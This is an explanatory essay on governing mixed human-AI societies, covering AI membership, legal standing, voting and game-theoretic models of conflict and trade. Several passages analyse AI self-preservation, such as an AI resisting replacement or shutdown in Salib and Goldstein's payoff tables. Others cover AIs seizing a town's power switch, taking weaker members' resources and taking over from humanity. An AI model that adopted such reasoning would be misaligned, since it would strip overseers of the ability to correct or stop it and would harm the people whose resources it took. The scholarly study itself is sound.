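# Governing Societies of Humans and Advanced AI: Norms, Enforcement, Membership and Joint Decisions

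## What a mixed human-AI society is

A mixed human-AI society is a group of humans and AI systems that live under shared rules and a common way of settling disputes. The AI systems are agents, meaning programs built around a large language model that can plan, remember, use tools and act for long stretches without a human directing each step. Writers on the subject ask how the answers to old political questions change when some of the parties are machines, possibly far more capable than the humans. The questions are who belongs, who makes the rules, what follows when someone breaks them, and what a dissenting minority may do. Writers draw on political philosophy, law, game theory, the mathematics of voting and experiments with groups of agents.

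One example of a mixed society is an imaginary town with 100 human members and 10 AI members. They all depend on one town budget and one power supply, which heats the humans' homes and runs the computers that the AI members need to operate. In a cold week, there is not enough power to heat every home and run every computer.

*Self-governing systems* (2025), a paper from Imperial College London and Stanford, describes a hypothetical office where an energy-monitoring agent keeps turning off the lights and heating to meet its savings goal, and the staff keep turning them back on. Its larger example is an eco-village whose residents and AI systems have to decide together how to share energy, water and space.

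### Rules, disputes and consequences

Humans and AI systems form a mixed society only if they have common rules, a way to settle disputes, and consequences for breaches. Ten AI systems running a town's pumps and answering its letters would not be enough to make the town a mixed society. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, illustrate the difference with agents on the open internet, each gathering information, posting and negotiating for its own user. These agents may deal with one another all day, but they have no such shared rules or enforcement. Once a platform fixes how they may interact, makes them disclose certain things and penalises manipulation, they begin to form a society.

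Lee and colleagues set three further conditions for societies made up only of AI agents. First, each agent must have objectives, either its own or its user's, that it can pursue against the others, so a planner, a coder and a reviewer that exist only to produce one program count as a single unit. Second, the agents must make their own decisions, so trading algorithms that execute a fixed strategy form, at most, a society of the firms that wrote them. Third, the population must be large, with lasting interactions. They conclude that, by this standard, no valid society of AI agents exists yet. The size condition matters less for questions of government, since even a town of 110 has to decide who goes without heating.

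In *Self-governing systems*, members can also break the rules and change them. A fuse that cuts off any computer drawing too much current is a physical limit, not a rule of this kind. If the rule is that each member should stay within its allowance, a member can break it, and there can then be an excuse, a penalty, an appeal, or a decision that the rule was a bad one.

### A working vocabulary

A member is a human or AI system that has rights and duties under the society's rules. A member's standing is the set of rights and duties it has, and standing can differ between members.

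A norm is a shared expectation about how members should behave, and others treat breaking it as wrong. The town has a norm if people avoid heavy loads between six and eight in the evening and resent a neighbour who doesn't. If most people do their laundry on Sundays but nobody minds when someone picks another day, that is only a habit. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes norms that someone writes down and imposes on agents from norms that grow out of imitation and feedback among the agents themselves. The town could have both kinds, and they could conflict.

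A sanction is a penalty that a member receives for breaking a norm, or a reward for keeping one. Fines, smaller power allowances and rebates for saving electricity are all sanctions.

Members who dislike a rule can either leave the group (exit) or stay and argue or vote for a change (voice). Some rules are entrenched, which means an ordinary majority cannot change them. If all 110 members of the town vote, 56 votes carry an ordinary motion, but the town might require three quarters, or 83 votes, to repeal the rule that no home loses its heating in winter.

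### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, an AI acts only as a delegate for a person or body, its principal. This is roughly the current arrangement. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that electronic agents already conclude trades and negotiate contracts for humans without being persons in law, and *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats a building, or a whole city, as a society of such negotiating agents. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI is classed as an object of the law wherever laws have addressed the question. When an object does harm, courts look for a person to hold responsible, much as they do with a faulty product or a dog. So if the baker's AI draws twice its allowance of power, the baker is liable. The AI may act for the baker within the town's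 rules, but it holds nothing in its own name.

An AI agent's owner can be held responsible for the harm it causes only while it has an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue.

Their remedy leads to an intermediate arrangement, in which an AI has limited legal standing, as companies do. Legal personhood is recognition in law as a holder of rights and duties. Leibo and colleagues treat it as a bundle from which a society can grant only the parts it finds useful. One of their combinations is "sanctionability without suffrage", in which the AI can be penalized but cannot vote. Maritime law offers a precedent that doesn't require anyone to believe a ship has a mind. When a shipowner is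 out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to settle the claim.

A proposal in Delaware would put something close to this into practice. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. The company could own property, take on obligations, sue and be sued. A single owner, human or corporate, would have to keep it adequately funded and would otherwise be shielded from its debts, except in cases of fraud or wilful lawbreaking. Officials could suspend the company or ask a court to dissolve it, and the trial would end after 30 months. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would have courts presume that the agent knew whatever it could derive from its training and intended the foreseeable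 results of its acts, which would avoid awkward arguments about what goes on inside a machine. Both writers have a stake in the plan. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would sit on the committee that admits companies, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the partnership behind it.

Strictly, the legal person here is the company, and the AI is its manager. But Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that such a company would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation, and that almost any rights granted to AI start a slide towards human disempowerment. In the town, an AI with this kind of standing would have its own account, buy its own power and pay its own fines, but it would have no say in what the allowance should be.

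Full membership would give it that say. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) base their philosophical case on John Rawls, who held that a person in the political sense is anyone with a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. They argue that an AI could have both capacities without feeling anything, and could then make claims on the community in its own right. They do not believe any current system qualifies, and their argument is contested; Hoel and Aguirre, for instance, make consciousness a requirement. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also reject extending human rights and duties to such an AI unchanged, since it has no use for health care and may badly need guaranteed electricity. A full member is one whose claims count for their own sake and who shares in making the rules, though its rights may be quite different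 from a human's.

A town could run all three arrangements at once, with different standing for different AI members. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, go further and suggest that an agent's identity matters less than whether it can fill a role. They observe that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. The argument has some merit, but these roles were designed with humans in mind. The rules for juries, for example, do not cover a juror that copies itself during a trial.

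### How AI members differ from human ones

An AI member can run as many instances, or copies, at once, all using the same weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Suppose the town divides its power equally, so that each of its 110 members has a little under 1%. If one AI member starts ten more copies of itself and the town counts each copy as a member, the 11 copies together hold 11 of 120 shares, or about 9% of the power. Equal votes would multiply in the same way. Refusing to count the copies is also difficult, because Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that there is any clear answer to how many persons such a system contains, given that the copies can later merge.

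Pausing an AI has no close human equivalent. According to *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), an AI that is suspended with its weights and state fully preserved keeps its identity and has not been deleted. Suspension therefore seems mild, and useful in an emergency, but a paused member can't speak at its own hearing. If the town suspends an AI member during a dispute over electricity, someone else has to argue its side, and any appeal deadline has to be paused too.

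Developers can also edit an AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) lists user feedback, regulation and retraining on new data among the things that modify AI systems in use. An AI member of the town may therefore not keep a promise after a software update. For example, it might agree in October to cut its consumption on cold evenings, be retrained by its developer in November, and no longer be inclined to keep the agreement by December, even though its name and account are the same. The humans could reasonably ask whether they should have negotiated with the developer.

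Restoring an AI member brings back an earlier saved copy and discards what came after. If the town fines a member for overdrawing power and its operator then restores last month's copy, that copy won't remember the offence or the fine, so anything the member learned from the penalty is lost. The town can still collect the money if its rules hold the restored copy responsible for what the discarded one did.

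The speed of AI members causes trouble even when everyone behaves well. Many human procedures rely on participation taking time. Suppose the town lets any member object to the budget and promises to consider every objection before voting. A resident might write one objection in an evening, while an AI member could produce thousands, all relevant, and the vote would never take place. Lee and colleagues anticipate a similar problem among AI agents, in which a turn-taking rule that works with a few agents fails with many because some learn to flood the channel.

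Instances of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten instances of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against one another on questions with one right and one wrong answer. The correlation between any two agents' errors, written ρ, came to about 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

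N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which for ten agents gives 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. Forty agents were worth hardly more. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, and a single agent on its own 70.2%. So if the town's ten AI members are all instances of one model and all ten forecast a mild winter, the council has heard something closer to one opinion than to ten.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to stronger systems. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, and the questions came from a set built around popular misconceptions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions more generally that two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will seem to depend on each other even if they don't. But difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Begin and colleagues compared versions of one model before and after the training stage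 that tunes it to preferred answers, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 on the same kind of questions. Mixing two model families lowered it to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A town that wants second opinions from its AI members should probably consider which companies they come from.

All of these differences would arise even if the AI members were no cleverer than the average resident. Greater ability is a separate difference, and may be the most serious one for institutions. Rawls took it as a background condition of justice that people's powers are similar enough that "no one among them can dominate the rest", and that the united force of others can block anyone's plans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this holds once artificial persons join. They also report that Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic tested in 2026, found and exploited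 serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, in almost every case with no human help beyond an initial prompt. The town's last resort against an AI member that ignores its rulings is to cut its power using a software-controlled switch. A member with those skills might take control of the switch first, leaving the other 109 members unable to enforce the rulings against it.

### Where things stand in late 2026

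AI agents now carry out long tasks alone and in teams. An agent can start copies of itself, give each a part of the job and combine the results. Nearly all of this work falls under the first arrangement, with a person or company as principal.

Company-like standing for AI exists only in drafts so far. Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expected the Delaware bill to reach the legislature in 2027. By contrast, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). These laws have little immediate effect because US law already does not recognise AI systems as persons. They mainly stop judges from changing that.

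Full membership of a political community remains a proposal for AI systems. Researchers have designed institutions for it on paper and tested parts of them in simulated societies of agents. They have also run a growing number of experiments on groups of people and machines. These experiments suggest mechanisms that designers could use, but *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cautions that they do not by themselves show that lasting shared institutions emerge.

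## Why stronger members would keep the common rules

Hume, in *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), argued that public usefulness is "the sole origin of justice". Rules about who owns what are useful only under certain conditions. If nature supplied everyone with everything they could want, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours, and in a bad enough famine nobody would respect the division. He then imagined creatures who live among humans and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought common humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not owe them justice, and the creatures could own nothing that their masters chose to take.

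Humans who live with much stronger AI systems could end up in the position of the creatures Hume describes. Suppose the town's ten AI members can run the power station by themselves and have nothing to fear from a hundred angry residents. On Hume's account, the residents would have heating in a cold week only as long as the AI members felt kindly towards them.

Other philosophers have tied justice to rough equality of power. Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so everyone has something to gain from a common authority. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), treated morality as the limits that self-interested people would accept in return for the benefits of cooperation. He accepted that, on his theory, someone who gains most by coercing another person has no reason to hold back.

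John Rawls counted rough equality among the background conditions of justice. But he asked which principles people would choose if they did not know how strong they would be, so being stronger does not entitle anyone to better terms. On this view, a much stronger AI could still owe justice to weaker humans. However, if the AI has no sense of justice, Rawls gives it no motive to fulfill that obligation.

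A strong member might therefore keep the rules because it benefits from doing so, or because it cares what happens to the others. Most of the recent argument has been about whether strong members do benefit from keeping the rules.

### Why both sides might attack

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. The AIs they consider can plan strategically and have goals that humans do not want them to pursue. Under present law, such an AI is its developer's property. If, for example, its goals overlap with the developer's by 40%, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can't achieve anything once it is turned off, so it has a reason to resist. And because police and courts would side with the developer, it has a reason to treat humans in general as opponents.

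Each side can attack the other or ignore it. Attacking means trying to remove the other side permanently, since a partial attack would invite retaliation. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking complete control of them. In each cell below, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
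| **AIs ignore** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

If the humans attack, the AIs get 1000 by attacking and nothing by leaving the humans alone. If the humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by leaving the humans alone. So whatever the humans do, the AIs do better by attacking, and the same is true for the humans. Both attack and get 1000 each, when they could have had 3000 each if both had left the other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

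Only the ranking of the payoffs matters here, not the exact numbers. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains what the loser would have used, that attacking is better than being attacked, and that the most is destroyed when both sides attack. They acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their choice therefore partly builds in the bleak result. If the result holds, threatening the AI with fines or criminal penalties won't help, because an AI that already expects to be shut down has nothing more to lose.

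### Why protection from deletion is not enough

One remedy is to give AIs a few protective rights, such as a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed needlessly. Owners could still keep an AI working on the owners' projects all day. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this game, humans choose between exploiting the AI and leaving it alone, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying. With these rights, if humans exploit the AI and it obeys, the AI gets 1500 and the humans get 3500. The AI would get only 1000 from a fight, and the humans would get only 3000 from leaving it alone, so neither gains by changing its choice.

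However, this peace could break down if humans stopped exploiting the AI, because it could then gain 5000 from a surprise attack, compared with 3000 from remaining peaceful.

It is also fragile. Lower the payoff for a one-sided attack from 5000 to 3999, and no protective right can work. The AI needs more than 1000 to make obedience worthwhile, the humans need to keep more than 3000, and there is only 3999 to share. Put generally, if T is the payoff from a one-sided attack, R the payoff from mutual peace and P the payoff from mutual attack, protective rights can prevent war only when

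T > R + P

Even then, the AI has little reason to believe the promise. Whatever these rights give the AI comes out of the humans' share, so humans would always gain by taking the rights back, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger.

### What contracts, property and lawsuits add

Trade is different because both sides can gain. Without courts, a buyer who has the goods does best by refusing to pay, and a seller who has the money does best by keeping the goods. Both sides expect this, so they don't trade. If each can sue the other for breach, neither gains by cheating. In Salib and Goldstein's figures, each side gets 3 from a completed deal and 1 if there is no deal.

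The two sides could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein turn to ordinary bargains instead. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Each side gains only 3 from a deal, compared with 5000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, and an attack ends the trading. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5001, which is more than an attack would have gained.

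| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0, 5000 | over 5000, over 5000 |

The right to make contracts would be of little use to an AI by itself. The AI also needs property rights, because it would have no reason to earn anything that anyone could confiscate. Owning property would also give it something to lose, so a court could usefully fine it. And it needs to be able to sue for harm (a tort claim), because if humans could damage it with impunity, their offers would be closer to threats. Together, these rights resemble the limited legal standing that companies have. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote, and point out that foreign companies and resident non-citizens often have secure contracts and property without voting rights.

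Trade does not remove the danger entirely. If the AIs expect an attack, they still do better by attacking, since 1000 is more than nothing. Salib and Goldstein recognise that the new game is a stag hunt, in which cooperation is best for both sides but only if both choose it. They think the large rewards of cooperation favour the peaceful outcome. How strongly they do so depends on how long each side expects the trading to last. Let C be the total that an AI expects from trade, and p the probability it assigns to humans cooperating. Trade is the better bet when

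pC > 5000p + 1000(1 − p), or p > 1000 / (C − 4000)

At 1,667 deals, where C is 5001, the AI would have to be 99.9% sure that the humans would cooperate. At 2,000 deals it would have to be 50% sure, and at 5,000 only about 9%. A relationship that has barely passed the break-even point does not protect against mutual suspicion. This supports Salib and Goldstein's advice to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans who trade with weak AIs when they could dominate them are giving something up, which makes their intention to cooperate more believable.

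Patience also matters, because an AI that values later gains sufficiently less than immediate ones would attack however long the trading might last. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic in expecting that this discounting, which they leave out, would generally just increase the number of deals required. If each deal is worth δ times the one before it, an endless series of deals is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which is more than 5000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI would attack if it valued a gain a year away at less than about 80% of the same gain today. Other payoffs would change this threshold but not remove it.

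There is some evidence that trade makes peace more likely among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But humans have similar abilities even when their armies are unequal, so these findings may not apply to AIs that are far more capable than people.

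### How strong is too strong

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three classes. Humans can reliably control a low-power AI, however much its interests conflict with theirs. A high-power AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. A moderate-power AI has some chance of escaping human control, but a fight would be risky for it. The moderate-power class is wide and could include systems far better than humans at most things.

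Their argument applies only to moderately powerful AIs. A low-power AI poses no large-scale threat with or without rights. A high-power AI has nothing to fear from a war and may want nothing that humans could sell, so it has no reason to prefer trade. In their view, if the first AIs considered for rights are this powerful, humans will die whether or not those AIs get rights.

One of their illustrations, with the numbers changed, shows that an AI can approach high power gradually and that its terms could be very poor for humans long before it is all-powerful. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gives them more than that. Now suppose the AIs have a 99% chance of winning. They can expect about 79% from a war, so humans could keep at most about 21% in a settlement.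 If the war would also destroy only 1% of resources, the AIs could expect 98%, and humans could keep at most 2%.

It is hard to know which class a system belongs to. Salib and Goldstein's example of a low-power AI was GPT-4, which its developer could turn off instantly. Newer models are harder to classify because one of them, Mythos Preview, can break into every major operating system.

### Trading with weaker members, or taking from them

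Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI better than humans at everything could still gain from trading with them. Their argument rests on comparative advantage, which economists use to explain why rich countries trade with poor ones. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, losing $500 in billings. An accountant takes an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster, but she saves $200 by hiring the accountant.

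An AI could face the same choice. Salib and Goldstein imagine one whose only goal is to find prime numbers. Even if it could maintain its own servers better than any human, steering a repair robot would take computing time away from finding primes. It might prefer to hire humans for the repairs and give them something it can produce easily in return, such as a vaccine formula. This arrangement could continue however clever the AI became, as long as it remained short of computing power.

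The result depends on what the AI is short of. Humans need energy to live, but not specialised computer chips. As Salib and Goldstein admit, an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power production and let humans "starve in the dark". The town's shared power supply is a small example of this problem.

Suppose a resident does repair work worth 5 units a day to one of the AI members, which pays her 2 units and so gains 3. If the AI took the land and electricity she uses and ran computers with them, it would gain 50 units a day, 47 more than it gains by trading with her. Comparative advantage shows that both sides can gain from trade compared with no trade, but not that the stronger side gains more by trading than by taking the weaker side's resources.

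The cost of taking the resident's things might still protect her. But if a takeover would cost the AI 10,000 units in damage, it would recover the loss in about 213 days and be ahead from then on. This also points to a weakness in the payoff tables, which treat the prize for a successful attack as a lump sum of 5000 but let trade earn indefinitely, even though a captured power station would also keep producing.

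Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might end the shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors, and then no longer need the humans' share. This is possible, but the residents would have to survive until the reactors were running, and land or raw materials might run short next.

### Whether AIs would leave humans out

Even if each AI needs the others to respect its property, the AIs may not need to respect anyone else's. Yudkowsky and Soares make this objection in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, pointing out that humans have property law but never extended it to the dodo. They also question whether there will be many separate AIs at all. One might get so far ahead that it controls everything, or several might merge or build a joint successor.

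An AI that took from humans might not damage its reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who sees him concludes that he is a thief. AIs might also have ways of trusting one another that humans can't share, such as inspecting each other's minds or jointly supervising the construction of a third AI that represents them both. Humans invited into such a deal couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

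Some writers compare laws that put humans in charge of AI to a city charter that gives most of the property and all the big decisions to mice, which vote by running across a board with options written on it. They expect that the city's human inhabitants would soon hold nearly all the real power, whatever the charter said.

The University of Oxford's *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture on practical ethics and law, gives another reason to doubt that AIs would value human-style rules. General rules help people because people have limited memories, play favourites and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law. They might still want to settle disputes, but they could do so case by case.

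Matthew Barnett, who is more hopeful, backs the Salib and Goldstein proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom* and defends it in the comments against the researcher Steven Byrnes. Byrnes objects, much as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that if AIs don't care about humans, all of them would gain by agreeing to take what humans own. If the town's ten AI members cut off the humans and divided the power equally, each would have 10%, eleven times what it had when all 110 members shared equally.

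Barnett first appeals to reputation. He argues that people mostly avoid fraud and theft because these tend to fail, since societies develop ways to detect and punish them. When cheating starts to work, as with students who use chatbots to write their essays, institutions adapt. The example of the hen's eggs raises a serious difficulty for this reply, because punishment deters an AI from taking what humans own only if those with the power to punish regard the taking as robbery.

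He also appeals to precedent. People protect the elderly partly because they expect to be old themselves, and today's AIs may expect newer ones to overtake them. They would then have a reason to support a general norm against harming less capable agents. This is probably his best reply to the idea of an all-AI bargain. If ten AI members have just expelled a hundred humans for being weak, the weaker AIs may fear being expelled next, because any five of the ten could double their shares by expelling the other five. A rule that protects every member is safer for them than one that a strong coalition has already redrawn once. But AIs that can verify each other's intentions might be comfortable with a rule that protects only AIs.

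The harm that conflict would do to stronger members gives them a firmer reason to keep the common rules, at least for a while. Humans still control most of the physical world, and Barnett expects that an AI that attacked them would face a severe backlash. Salib and Goldstein want humans to stay able to inflict serious harm in a conflict. An off switch that worked only some of the time would help, and so would a system that could cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Such devices would let the weaker party make its resentment felt, which Hume's creatures could not do.

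Barnett accepts that the backlash would weaken as humans lost economic importance, but thinks AIs would then have less reason to harm them. Few people today have reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who control very little. This comparison is not very reassuring, because people have often displaced hunter-gatherers for their land, and the resident with 50 units' worth of land and electricity is in the same situation. Barnett does consider the related case of wild animals, which humans kill by clearing forests without meaning to harm them. He expects humans to fare better because they can negotiate, trade and organise, and might eventually enhance their own abilities.

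Another participant in the discussion, who sides mostly with Byrnes, thinks the disagreement depends on how AI will develop. Barnett expects progress to be gradual and spread across many systems, so that no AI or group of AIs can safely ignore everyone else. Reputation and the likely losses from conflict would then have time to deter strong AIs from breaking the rules, though they probably wouldn't if one system or a few close allies pulled far ahead.

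### Members that care about others

Byrnes also doubts that incentives explain why human institutions work. Stealing never occurs to most people, so they never weigh the risk of prison. It doesn't occur to them because they want to behave in ways that people they respect would approve of. He suggests that perhaps 1% of people lack this motive, and the other 99% can keep them in check. In a society where nearly everyone lacked it, the police and judges would lack it too, and someone would have to guard against them.

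Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, give a mathematical form to part of this idea. They describe how far an agent cares about others with a number, λ. Agent i tries to maximise

Vᵢ = uᵢ + λW

where uᵢ is its own payoff and W is the total payoff of everyone, itself included. A purely selfish agent has λ = 0. A prosocial agent has a positive λ, so it gives some weight to the others' welfare.

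Contracts can refer only to what the parties can observe and verify. Suppose the town hires an AI member to inspect its water pumps. The council can check that an inspection took place, but not how careful it was, and pumps fail for too many reasons to trace a failure to one poor inspection. Compared with a hasty inspection, a careful one lowers the AI's payoff by 3 units and saves the town 10, so it raises the total by 7. A selfish AI does the hasty one, and no clause requiring care can change that, because nobody can tell whether the AI has complied. A prosocial AI is careful if 7λ is more than 3, which means a λ above about 0.43.

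Huang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Call any set of rules, payments and penalties a mechanism, M, and let ω stand for the circumstances that turn out to hold. W*(ω) is the highest total welfare possible in those circumstances, and W_S(M, ω) is the highest that selfish agents can reach in equilibrium under the mechanism. If contracts are incomplete in the required sense, the expected loss

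Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W_S(M, ω)]

is greater than zero for every mechanism available. Better drafting cannot bring it below a certain positive amount, but sufficiently prosocial agents can close the gap.

The phrase "in the required sense" matters because the proof assumes that, with some positive probability, the best joint actions are not an equilibrium for selfish agents under any available mechanism. A loss follows almost immediately from this assumption. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails where contracts can cover everything relevant, or where a designer can attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. They think such cases are unrealistic, and they are probably right for a town with ordinary inspectors and a limited budget.

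They also tested the idea on five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. Pairs of agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each also made a hidden choice between high and low effort. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's. When a program enforced contracts, the selfish agents scored 38.9% on a measure of efficiency and the prosocial ones 99.9%. Without contracts, the selfish agents scored zero and the prosocial ones 99.5%. When there was no hidden effort, the gap under enforced contracts was only 16 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

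Without either instruction, every model except GPT-4o, four of the five, played a simpler version of the game as if λ were close to zero. But the agents with no instruction were not always selfish. In the game with hidden effort, they scored 9.2% without a contract and 88.7% after agreeing on a written contract that they knew nobody would enforce. Talking and making a promise seem to have changed their behaviour a good deal.

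These experiments do not test Hume's case, because the agents were equally powerful. The kind of care Huang and colleagues describe might not protect a much weaker member. The resident's land and electricity would bring an AI member an extra 47 units a day. If losing them left her 30 units a day worse off, the total would still rise by 17, so an AI that maximised Vᵢ would take them at any value of λ. The more it cared about the total, the stronger its reason to take them would be. Huang and colleagues note that maximising total welfare can produce unfair outcomes, and that they chose games in which the best total was also fair. To be safe for the resident to live with, an AI would need some further commitment, such as leaving people what is theirs.

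The other members would also need to know that the commitment was real. In a companion experiment where agents shared a fishing pond, a single selfish agent could be enough to cause a collapse. Huang and colleagues propose that agents inspect each other's code before working together. In their experiments the prosocial motive was a line in the prompt, which is easy to check, but a motive that exists only in a model's trained weights is much harder to find. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to manage that kind of inspection and humans not to. If so, the town's residents would have to take one AI member's word for another's good intentions.

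## Who can be admitted as a member

Most of the town's human members were born there or moved in and never had to qualify, but an AI has to apply, so the town needs a test for admitting one.

Three cases help to compare the proposed tests for membership. The first is the AI agent that a haulage company uses to book its deliveries. The second is the archivist, an AI that has kept the town's records for thirty years, has outlived its owner, and has its own aim of preserving an honest history of the town. The third is a seven-year-old girl. Everyone agrees that she is a member, so if she fails a test, either the test is wrong or it measures something other than membership.

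### Everyone affected, or everyone bound

Democratic theorists mostly use one of two principles to decide who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests the decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone who has to obey it. A cut in the evening power supply would affect the girl, the archivist and the delivery agent, and all three would have to comply with it.

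But each principle only describes a relation to a decision, so to apply it the town must already know what sort of being can stand in that relation. If an interest is just a goal that can be met or not, the delivery agent has interests, but so does a tree that needs water. Defenders of the all-affected principle therefore have to say which interests count. They might count only those that involve experience, such as avoiding pain, or only the interest in living by one's own plans.

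The meaning of "having to obey" is just as unclear. It could mean that the law assigns someone duties, or that they can understand the rules and follow them. On the most demanding reading, they must also be able to judge whether the authority behind the rules is legitimate, because obeying a law as a law is different from avoiding a danger such as a cliff edge.

| Who counts | Delivery agent | Archivist | Girl |
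|---|---|---|---|
| Affected: anything with a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affected: anyone with good or bad experiences | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Affected: anyone who lives by their own plans | No | Probably | Not yet |
| Bound: any legal person | No | No | Yes |
| Bound: anyone who can follow rules | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Bound: anyone who can judge legitimacy | Doubtful | Perhaps | Not yet |

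Legal personhood is a circular test for membership, because lawmakers decide who is a legal person. The existing members could keep anyone out by changing that definition.

The girl fails two of the tests for now, but nobody thinks the town may ignore her interests. The tests show whether someone can take part in politics, not whether their interests matter. Her parents speak for her until she can vote. An AI, by contrast, could argue brilliantly about the budget even if nothing could be good or bad for it. A full share in decisions seems to require both the ability to take part and interests that count. With the archivist, the hard part is finding out whether it has such interests.

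### Persons without feelings

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would test the archivist for Rawls's two capacities, not for feelings. The first is a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and be motivated by them. The second is the ability to form a view of what is worth pursuing, revise it and act on it rationally.

People exercise these capacities over a whole life, so an artificial person would have to persist. An instance that runs for a few minutes might conceivably feel something, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are unsure that it could be a person even in principle. Their candidate is therefore an agent with memory, lasting commitments and a stable character, not a bare model. The agent would not have to be smarter than an ordinary human.

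The delivery agent fails this test because its aims are the company's and it has no way to revise them. The archivist does better, but thirty years of devotion to one aim doesn't show that it has a sense of justice. If it would falsify the electricity accounts to keep the archive running, it lacks one of the two capacities. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls included children by counting capacities that ordinarily develop in due course, with guardians exercising a child's rights until then. This protects the girl, but it would not obviously protect an AI that a developer could train to have a sense of justice and hasn't, because Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect these capacities to appear only if someone deliberately builds them.

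Howells-Whitaker and Lazar leave out sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, because Rawls wanted principles that people of different religions and philosophies could all accept. These people disagree about whether a machine can feel, and research may not settle it. Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* that scientists can keep improving their measurements of AI systems, but someone will always have to judge whether what they measure is consciousness. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar add that sentience might not secure much protection anyway, since it is widely accepted that pigs are sentient and this has done little to protect them.

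Howells-Whitaker and Lazar see four possible responses to the idea that a machine without feelings could be a person:

- Revise Rawls's account by adding a requirement of sentience. They object that this brings back the kind of disputed doctrine he was trying to keep out.
- Reject the account because it leads to artificial persons. Lazar once defended this option, but both now think it gives up a measured way of handling deep disagreement just when people need one.
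- Extend human personhood to these AIs on the same terms. They think the differences are too great, including what an AI needs in order to go on existing and why it would cooperate at all.
- Rethink what persons owe one another when some of them are artificial. They tentatively choose this one.

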